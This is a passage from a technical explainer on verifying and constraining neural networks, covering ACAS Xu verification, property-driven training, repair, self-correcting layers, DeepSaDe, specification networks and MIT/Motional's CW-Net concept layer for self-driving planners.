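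If x can be as low as −3, A lies between 2 and 8 and B between 0 and 2. The output could then be as high as 2 − 2 + 5 × 2 = 10. It does reach 10 at x = −3, so this input is a counterexample and the property is false.

Interval bounds can also raise false alarms. Suppose the output is instead 2 + A + 5B and must be at most 16 for x between −3 and 0. The highest values of A and B give a bound of 2 + 8 + 10 = 20, which is over the limit. But A reaches 8 only at x = 0 and B reaches 2 only at x = −3, so the output never exceeds 14. The verifier can avoid the false alarm by splitting the range at x = −2. The bound is then 2 + 4 + 10 = 16 for x between −3 and −2, and 2 + 8 + 0 = 10 for x between −2 and 0, so the property holds.

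Other verifiers, such as Marabou, pass the network's arithmetic to a solver, which treats each neuron as either off (0) or on. A network with 300 neurons can have about 10⁹⁰ combinations of off and on, so the solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

### ACAS Xu: five numbers and a turn

Researchers usually test these methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, explain that the system was originally a 2 GB table, too large for many drones, and that engineers compressed it into 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers as input: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and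 a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

One of the ten standard properties covers an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching:

- **If** it is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3°) of straight ahead, its heading is almost opposite, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more (980 for one's own),
- **then** "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score.

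At those speeds, the aircraft would cover the distance between them in less than a second.

Unlike the traffic-light constraints, this property depends on the input as well as the output, because "clear of conflict" is wrong only for certain inputs. A layer for label constraints, such as CCN+, could not enforce this property because it receives only the scores.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, a 2025 overview, calls ACAS Xu the field's oldest benchmark, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still includes it. The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. They showed that only 9 of the 45 networks had all their required properties.

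The property leaves a lot open. Any of the four turns satisfies it, even a turn in the wrong direction. It also applies to one exact position, although the system's sensors are imprecise. Leino and colleagues explain that the system therefore averages the scores over several possible positions, weighted by their probability. Suppose the other aircraft may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, with equal probability:

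| Possible position | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly left | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Slightly right | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The network satisfies the property in both positions, but the system still recommends "clear of conflict", so proving the property for the network does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), earlier work did prove collision avoidance for complete simulated encounters, using open-source networks related to ACAS Xu.

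### Training with the property in the loss

Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* that networks rarely satisfy such properties by default. One remedy is to add the property to the training loss. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for translating a logical formula into a penalty with a gradient. Two examples are fuzzy logic and DL2, which *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) compares.

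DL2 works directly with the network's scores, which don't have to lie between 0 and 1. It turns "a is at most b" into the amount by which a exceeds b, "and" into addition, and "or" into multiplication. Suppose the network scores "clear of conflict" at 5, weak left at 3, weak right at 4, strong left at 1 and strong right at 2. The property requires at least one turn to beat "clear of conflict", so the penalty is

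(5 − 3) × (5 − 4) × (5 − 1) × (5 − 2) = 24

The penalty falls to zero as soon as any turn's score reaches 5. Its slope is steepest for weak right, which needs the smallest increase, so training mostly raises the score of the network's second choice.

A penalty on the training examples alone would ignore the inputs between them. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the usual solution, in which training looks for the worst violation near each example:

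total loss = prediction loss + λ × (largest penalty within a distance ε of the example)

PGD searches for this worst case, as it does in adversarial training. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, 2025) replaces the single distance ε with a box that has its own range for each input. This suits ACAS Xu, whose properties specify such ranges. Flinkow applied the method to handwritten digits and to a network that controls a glider drone.

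It is still unclear which differentiable logic best suits this kind of training, according to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), although Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues proposed a common language for defining and comparing these logics in *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023).

Whichever logic engineers use, PGD can miss the worst input, so they still need a verifier afterwards. A method called ART avoids this by computing the penalty from bounds on the network's output over the whole region. If the penalty reaches zero, the bounds prove the property. But training may never bring the penalty to zero, and Leino and colleagues expect the method to be difficult to use or to need a lot of computation on networks of realistic size.

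### Training in a loop with a verifier

Zavatteri and colleagues use a verifier to generate training examples. Their program trains a network, verifies it and collects up to 50 counterexamples. It then changes each counterexample's output just enough to satisfy the property. In the two-neuron example, the counterexample x = −3 has an output of 10 and the nearest permitted output is 0, so the program adds the pair (−3, 0) to the training data. It also adds some similar pairs, then trains a new network from scratch. It repeats this process until the verifier finds no counterexamples.

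They tested the method on a household robot rather than on ACAS Xu. The network takes 28 numbers describing a room and rates eight actions from 1 to 5 for how appropriate they are. One property requires mopping to have the lowest rating, or tie for it, whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. The other requires mopping near a person never to be rated higher than mopping near an animal. This second property compares the network's outputs for two different rooms, so the verifier must analyse two copies of the network at once.

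They tried five small networks, with 54 to 100 hidden neurons, at three learning rates each:

| Property | Runs that ended with a proof | Rounds of training | Total time | Mean squared error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mopping near a child | 15 of 15 | 16 to 65 | 14 minutes to 2.5 hours | About 0.06 → at most 0.067 |
| Mopping near people and animals | 15 of 15 | 2 to 136 | 43 seconds to 14 hours | About 0.06 → 0.066 to 0.161 |

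An error of 0.06 corresponds to about one point on the five-point scale, and 0.161 to about 1.6 points.

Enforcing the child property seems to barely reduce the networks' average agreement with human ratings, partly because the property applies to so few examples. In 98% of the data, no child is close enough for it to apply. In about three-quarters of the remaining 2%, people did not give mopping the lowest rating, which violates the property. The certified networks therefore contradict most of the human ratings in the situations that the property covers.

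Training took most of the time in nearly every run, but verification time can be unpredictable. With 100 neurons, verification took 22 seconds in one run and 96 minutes in another. The loop is also not guaranteed to end. Zavatteri and colleagues argue that it ends with high probability if the network is large enough, and leave a fuller analysis to future work.

### Changing the weights afterwards

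Repair starts from a trained network and looks for a small change to the weights that makes the property true. The two-neuron network shows why "small" is hard to define. Its output must be at most 0 for x between −3 and 0, but is 10 at x = −3.

One repair lowers the constant in the output formula from 2 to −8, which lowers the output by 10 for every x, including the inputs on which the network was right. Another repair changes the weight of neuron B from 5 to 0. The output at x = −3 becomes 0, and the output for x above −2.33 doesn't change because B was already off there. But at x = −5, which the property doesn't cover, the output falls from 42 to 2.

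Larger networks have the same problem, since every weight affects the outputs for many inputs. Leino and colleagues warn that repair can damage accuracy on inputs outside the scope of the property. They describe a method that provably repairs networks built from neurons like A and B, but note that it relies on heuristics to preserve accuracy. Their experiments don't include a repaired network, so they don't measure how much repair would reduce accuracy on ACAS Xu.

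### A layer that reorders the scores

Leino and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and add a self-correcting layer, which receives both the input and the network's scores. For each new input, it works in three steps:

1. It checks which properties apply. For the head-on property, it compares the distance, direction, heading and speeds with the stated limits.
2. If the scores satisfy all the properties that apply, it returns them unchanged.
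3. Otherwise, it looks for an order of the five advisories that satisfies them and rearranges the scores to match.

For example, another property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Suppose the scores are 100 for "clear of conflict", 900 for weak left, 300 for weak right, 140 for strong left and 500 for strong right. The layer can reorder these scores to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, and weak left is still the recommended turn.

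Leino and colleagues prove that the layer changes the top advisory only if no permitted order of the scores keeps that advisory on top. So the layer never lowers accuracy if the correct advisory is always permitted. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties concern only the order of the scores, so the layer can enforce them without a verifier. If two properties contradict each other on some input, the layer gives no advisory for that input.

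The table compares the layer with ART. It also includes a second task, Collision Detection, in which a network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Each of the task's 500 properties requires the prediction to stay the same within a small box around one input.

| Method | ACAS Xu networks that are safe | ACAS Xu accuracy | Collision properties guaranteed | Collision accuracy |
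|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 9 of 45 | 100% | 328 of 500 | 99.9% |
| ART | 45 of 45 | 94% | 481 of 500 | 96.8% |
| Self-correcting layer | 45 of 45 | 100% | 500 of 500 | 99.9% |

The training data for the original ACAS Xu networks isn't public, so the test labels come from the networks themselves, and their accuracy is 100% by definition. Accuracy here means agreement with the original networks, even where they are wrong. ART's networks disagree with them on about 6% of the test inputs, and some of those disagreements could be improvements.

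The layer's 100% is also less impressive than it looks, because the layer matched the original networks without ever having to overrule them. Leino and colleagues note that some violations do require a different advisory, but none of the 225,000 random test inputs contained one. This is a good argument for verification, since random testing missed these violations.

For Collision Detection, the layer stores the network's answer for each of the 500 inputs and returns it for anything in the surrounding box. This guarantees all 500 properties but doesn't change the output for inputs outside the boxes. ART changes the network itself, which might make it more stable there too, though the table doesn't measure that.

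On ACAS Xu, the layer took 0.26 milliseconds per decision, on a large graphics card that a small drone would not carry. The time hardly depends on the size of the network. With ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 24 million parameters, the layer took 0.82 milliseconds to enforce the rule that the five highest scores must all belong to the same broad class of object. The original classifier broke this rule on about 98% of its inputs, and the layer removed every violation without lowering accuracy.

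Gradients can pass through the layer, so engineers can also use it in training. Leino and colleagues tried a simple version of this and found no clear advantage over attaching the layer to a finished network. That isn't surprising on tasks like ACAS Xu, where the layer almost never changes an output and so has almost no effect on the gradients.

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, use a similar idea for networks that predict motion. Such a network might, for example, predict that a parked car will drift away with no throttle. They divide the inputs into regions, use a trusted physical model to estimate the permitted range of outputs in each, and clip any prediction outside that range. This reduced violations by orders of magnitude compared with training under the same constraints, but prediction error was slightly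 larger.

For ACAS Xu, engineers can also use the original table to decide where to trust the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a system that divides the inputs into boxes along the table's grid. For each box, a verifier checks whether every advisory the network could give agrees with the table. Where the check fails, the table can presumably take over. This is a much stricter standard than checking ten properties, because it covers every situation in the table. In an earlier version for horizontal manoeuvres, the network took up more memory than the part of the table stored with it, which suggests that the system needed little of the table.

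### DeepSaDe: a solver sets the last layer

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) proves the property during training. It trains every layer except the last with ordinary gradient descent. The last layer computes the output as a weighted sum, and a MaxSMT solver finds its weights, treating the property as a hard condition and good predictions as soft ones. This resembles ROAD-R's MaxSAT correction, but the solver chooses weights instead of labels and can handle real numbers.

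The program covers all possible inputs by calculating interval bounds from the input up to the last layer, as in the two-neuron example. The solver must then find weights that satisfy the property for every combination of values within those bounds. If the property mentions an input, such as a person's income, an extra connection copies that input directly to the last layer so the solver can use it.

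Each update of the earlier layers changes the bounds, so the property may then fail. The program therefore saves candidate networks right after the solver runs. The guarantee covers all inputs within set limits, which Goyal and colleagues take from the lowest and highest values in the data. It wouldn't cover a loan applicant with a higher income than anyone in the data.

The table compares DeepSaDe with networks trained with a penalty, except on the digit task, where the comparison network has no constraint. "Violation nearby" is the share of examples for which Marabou found a violation after changing each input by at most a tenth of its range. DeepSaDe had no violations anywhere. On the last two tasks, an answer counts as correct only if every part of it is correct.

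| Task and constraint | Comparison: consistency | Comparison: violation nearby | Performance, comparison → DeepSaDe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending stays within limits set by income | 93.5% | 97% | Squared error 30.5 → 38.4 | 4 minutes → 28 hours |
| No loan for people with low income and no credit history | 100% | 0.2% | 80.2% → 80.0% | 45 seconds → 7 minutes |
| A Beatles song is rock or pop | 99.97% | 42% | 82.5% → 80.1% | 2 minutes → 2 hours |
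| Labels for four digits add up to more than 10 | 88.0% | Not measured | 23.9% → 6.6% | 54 minutes → 63 hours |
| A sushi ranking is valid | 100% | Not measured | 4.1% → 11.1% | 5 minutes → 5 hours |

A high consistency score does not guarantee that a network will still obey a rule when its input changes slightly. In the music task, the network trained with semantic loss obeyed the Beatles rule on 99.97% of examples, but a small change to the input could make it break the rule on 42% of them.

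DeepSaDe's guarantee barely reduced accuracy on the loan task but reduced it substantially on the digits. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their interval bounds are very wide. The solver therefore has to satisfy the property even for combinations of values that no real input produces, which leaves it less freedom to fit the data.

For constraints on the output alone, a layer that enforces them is probably the better choice. On the sushi task, Ahmed and colleagues' semantic probabilistic layer also produced only valid rankings and got 20.8% of them entirely right, compared with 11.1% for DeepSaDe, although the networks differed. DeepSaDe is more useful for properties that depend on the input, which the semantic probabilistic layer wasn't designed to enforce. Goyal and colleagues didn't test DeepSaDe on ACAS Xu.

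### From five numbers to thousands of pixels

For images, the most common property to prove is that no small change to the pixels alters the answer. This is difficult because interval bounds widen with every layer. In the earlier example of a 32 × 32 colour image, changes of at most 8/255 could shift a score by 0.96. Suppose each neuron in the first layer can shift by that much. If the next layer adds up 100 such neurons with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, the bound on the shift in its result is 9.6 in either direction. No single change to the image is likely to push all 100 neurons to their limits at once, but interval bounds are calculated as if one could.

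Certified training deals with this by computing the loss from the bounds, so that the network learns to keep them narrow. Smaller weights are one way to do this, but they also make similar images harder to tell apart, so a network can gain provable robustness and lose accuracy on unaltered images. The same trade-off may explain ART's drop of about three points on Collision Detection, where the inputs were only a few numbers.

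Even a perfect result of this kind covers only images close to the ones in the test, and it treats all pixel changes of a given size alike. Fog or a different camera angle changes pixels in characteristic ways and by much more. A VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark is meant to describe such changes better by placing a generative network, which produces altered versions of a digit, in front of a digit classifier. The verifier must prove that the classifier is right on every image the generative network can produce within a set range.

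### A second network in the specification

A driving property such as "slow down when a stop sign appears" is harder still. ACAS Xu's properties begin with conditions such as "the distance is at most 1,800 feet", and distance is one of the network's inputs. When the inputs are pixels, no single input indicates whether there is a stop sign, so an engineer would have to describe every position, size, angle and lighting of every possible stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who could do this wouldn't need machine learning to detect stop signs.

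They therefore train a separate network, called a specification network, to detect the signs. If f is the network that controls the car and g is the specification network, the property for every image x becomes

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A solver can handle this because g, like f, consists of ordinary arithmetic. Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to accept several networks at once.

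They tested a simpler version on the German traffic signs: if g recognises a certain kind of sign, f must classify the image as that sign. To keep the proofs manageable, they reduced the images to 16 × 16 pixels and used only ten of the 43 kinds of sign. Each f had 36 hidden neurons and each g had 15. With five repetitions for each sign, all 50 proofs succeeded. The same test on handwritten digits found a counterexample in every run except one, which exceeded the 30-minute limit.

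The success on traffic signs is suspicious. The property covers every possible 16 × 16 image, including random noise, and nothing in the training encouraged f and g to agree on noise. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution explains the result. It may also be that some of the specification networks never output "yes", in which case the property would hold automatically for any f. A network with 15 hidden neurons that has to pick out one kind of sign among many could easily end up always answering "no". Xie and colleagues don't report how accurate the specification networks were, which would help to rule this out.

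Xie and colleagues also used a second network to make counterexamples more realistic. When a verifier searched for images on which a digit classifier was unsure, it mostly found random noise. They then added an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce typical images and does badly on others. They required the property only for images that the autoencoder could reproduce well, and the counterexamples began to look like digits.

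The guarantee from a proof about f and g depends on the accuracy of g. If g misses 2% of real stop signs, the property does not constrain f on those images, and the car may drive past all of them. The proof limits f's previously unknown failure rate to 2%, but that figure comes from an ordinary test of g on a finite set of photographs. If g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the car must slow down for the balloon to satisfy the property. If both networks learned from photographs without snow, both may miss a snow-covered sign, and the proof will still succeed. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could supply such networks.

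Leino and colleagues' layer offers a simpler way to get the same guarantee. It accepts any condition that a program can check on a new input, and g is such a program. Engineers could run g in the car and have the layer put "decelerate" first whenever g outputs "yes". The property would then hold for every image without a verifier, so neither network would have to be tiny. However, the car would need enough computing power to run both networks on every frame, whereas a proof uses g only once, before the car is on the road.

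## CW-Net: a layer of concepts in a real self-driving car

A safety driver in a self-driving test car has to anticipate the car's mistakes, but can't see why the network that plans its path makes each decision. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues put a layer of readable concepts, such as "close to cyclist", inside the planner of a real car and showed the driver each concept's value. The researchers are from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional, and *Nature* published a later version of the study in September 2026.

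Like the systems tested on BDD-OIA, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) derives driving actions from concepts. However, it links the concepts to actions with another trained layer instead of written rules.

### From a scene to a path

Motional's planner doesn't work from pixels. A separate perception system detects the road users, and the planner receives a description of them together with the map and the route. It then works in three steps:

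1. One part of the network proposes several candidate paths.
2. Another part combines each path with the scene and turns the pair into a list of numbers.
3. The last layer, called the reward layer, turns each list into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score.

The planner learned to score paths from 80 hours of driving by human experts. People can't interpret the lists of numbers in the second step, so they can't tell from them why one path scored higher than another.

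CW-Net replaces the reward layer with two new layers. The first turns each list into scores for concepts such as "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second computes the path's reward from those scores alone. A dashboard shows the concept scores for the chosen path as percentages.

### Fitted to a finished planner

Kenny and colleagues added the concepts after the planner had learned to drive. They froze the rest of the network and trained only the two new layers to match labels for the type of scene and reproduce the original planner's choice of path. In this respect CW-Net is like a post-hoc correction, because the concepts had no influence on what the rest of the network learned.

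In simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, CW-Net's driving scores differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at starting from a stop. These scores are averages, so the two planners could still make different decisions in individual scenes.

CW-Net was much worse at recognising the concepts. On scenes held out from training, its mean accuracy was 54%, with a recall of 77% and a precision of 23%, so roughly three out of four detections of a concept were false alarms. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says that training on 130 million labelled examples lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's figures. The published version also reports classification errors,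 according to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

Surprisingly, the planner drives as well as before even though all its decisions pass through such unreliable concepts. This is probably because the concept scores carry more information than their names suggest. Whether a cyclist is nearby depends mostly on the scene, which is the same for every candidate path. But the reward layer ranks the paths using only these scores, so small differences in the scores must also encode which path is better.

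The driver can't see most of those differences. The reward layer receives raw scores, but the dashboard shows them as percentages. With the usual conversion, raw scores of −5 and −8 both appear as less than 1%, although the gap between them could determine which path is chosen.

This matters for the main claim about CW-Net, that its explanations are "causally faithful". In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) writes that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered it. The architecture guarantees that the decision depends on the concept scores, but it depends on all the scores together, for all the candidate paths, so the concept with the highest percentage on the dashboard may not be the one that changed the decision. The guarantee also covers only the planner with the new layers. If an engineer restored the original reward layer, the dashboard could still display the concepts,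 but they would no longer determine the path.

### The parked cars and the traffic cone

Kenny and colleagues ran the road tests on a closed course or a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. They describe three situations in which the driver at first misunderstood why the car had stopped. Tomov says the planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", so these failures don't show how Motional's current cars behave.

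In the first situation, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the dashboard showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars beside the road. The driver moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The value fell and the car drove off.

This supports the explanation based on the parked cars, but the test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concepts ran in parallel with the planner and did not control the car. The dashboard therefore showed a concept that coincided with the stops. This was useful because the driver could test the explanation by moving the car, but it would have been equally useful from a system that did not claim to show the causes of its decisions.

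In the second situation, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. Shortly before each stop, the value of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" rose sharply, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. Kenny and colleagues compared the two runs by aligning their curves in time and measuring the distance between them. The distance was 1.12 for the concept and 1.6 for the car's speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events.

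Removing the cone shows that the car would have stopped without it, but not that "approaching stopped vehicle" caused the stop. A more direct test, which the concept layer makes easy, would be to hold that concept's score down in software and see whether the car drives on. Even then, the engineers wouldn't know what in the scene had raised the score. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can indicate that a scene resembles the training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not why.

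### A cyclist missing from the plan

In the third and most serious situation, the driver approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe. The car stopped every time, so the planner seemed to handle cyclists well, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Over time the driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

Kenny and colleagues later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists, so the detection didn't affect the paths it chose, which would have hit the cyclist. The car stopped only because a separate rule-based system overruled the planner. MIT News describes this as emergency braking that began when the car got too close.

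The driver's caution was sensible because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A car going half as fast needs about a quarter of the distance to stop, which matters if the back-up system brakes late.

The low value was a warning, but it wasn't enough to identify the fault. CW-Net misses some concepts that are present, and a planner could also stop for a cyclist because of another concept, such as "close to another vehicle". Kenny and colleagues suggest at one point that the training data may have included too few cyclists. If the planner had no inputs for cyclists, more training data would not have fixed the fault.

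The concept layer helped to expose the fault and the back-up system prevented the harm; neither could have replaced the other here. Without the back-up system, the first test could have ended in a collision before the driver had learned to watch the display. But the back-up system worked so well that a series of successful stops would have given the driver unjustified confidence in the planner if the concepts had not been shown.

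A simpler display might have exposed the fault sooner. The back-up system intervened each time, so a light that came on whenever it overruled the planner would have shown the driver that the planner had not stopped the car. Such a light needs no concept classifier and has no problem with precision. However, it comes on only after the planner has chosen a dangerous path, whereas the concept value was low before the car got close.

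The back-up system could prevent the collision because it didn't depend on the planner. It resembles the shields that Shi and colleagues add to neural controllers to replace dangerous commands with safe ones. But if the perception system had missed the cyclist, both the planner and the back-up system would presumably have failed, unless the back-up had its own sensors.

### Tests with people

Tests with one driver on a closed course can't show whether such explanations help people in general, so Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 participants, which recreated the main events from the three situations. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, while a control group saw generic ones so that both groups had a similar amount to read. The participants rated how far they agreed with the driver's initial, incorrect explanation.

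The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net (standard deviation 1.63) and 5.46 in the control group (standard deviation 0.89). The difference is large, about 1.6 standard deviations, and very unlikely to be due to chance. But this was a fairly easy test, because people who have just read that the car detected a stopped vehicle will be less inclined to blame a traffic cone.

The choice of situations also favoured CW-Net. In all three, the driver's first guess was wrong and the concepts pointed towards a better one. With a precision of 23%, there should be many other situations in which the driver is right and the dashboard shows a concept that isn't present in the scene. A fair test of the display would have to include such situations, because a driver who trusts it could replace a correct explanation with a false one.

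The published version also tests how well people can predict what the car will do, which is closer to what a safety driver needs. The Rundown describes one online study with nine experts from Motional and 30 other people, and another with 99 participants, not counting those excluded for failing attention checks. The second study compared CW-Net's explanations with information about speed and steering. Participants who saw the concepts made better predictions, including in surprising events.

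These studies used real scenes from Las Vegas, but a person was driving the car when the team recorded the scenes for the 99-person study. The studies are therefore not evidence that CW-Net can safely control a car on public roads. The participants also had no car to supervise. According to The Rundown, the project's web page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. It adds that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in each second the driver looks at the dashboard.

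### Rules that check what perception found

CW-Net's concepts do not restrict which paths it can choose. It could give "close to cyclist" a value of 99% and still choose a path through the cyclist, because the reward layer contains no rule that prevents this. Its training encourages it to imitate the original planner, including that planner's mistakes. Kenny and colleagues offer no proof that the car will behave safely in any set of situations, and their road tests are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

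An engineer could add a rule that uses the concepts, for example that the car must slow down whenever "close to cyclist" is above 50%. A layer like the one Leino and colleagues built could enforce this rule on every input. But in the cyclist test the value was below 1%, so the rule would not have applied, and the layer would have allowed a path into the cyclist.

The same rule would have worked if it had used the output of the perception system, which did detect the cyclist. Systems that check rules after perception work this way. The perception system lists objects with their types and positions, and a reasoning program compares the planned action with rules about those objects. An ontology can make the rules shorter and more general. If it defines cyclists and pedestrians as vulnerable road users, a single rule about the distance to vulnerable road users covers both.

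One ontology-based control loop for robots, tested in 2026 on the GOOSE dataset of outdoor scenes, reportedly followed its rules more than 95% of the time, and its reasoning took less than 10 milliseconds. That is fast enough for driving, since a car at 50 km/h moves only 14 centimetres in that time. But the 95% figure measures consistency with the rules, and it allows violations in up to one case in twenty. For a safety rule, it matters a great deal whether the robot stops or carries on in those cases. Ignite and Oxford Semantic Technologies offer a service that applies the same approach to traffic law, but the only support for it is the companies' own claims.

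A rule checker of this kind can catch a planner that fails to account for a cyclist, but like the back-up system, it relies on perception to detect the cyclist. To cover that gap, the car needs a second source of information, such as a LiDAR check that stops it for any solid object ahead, recognised or not.
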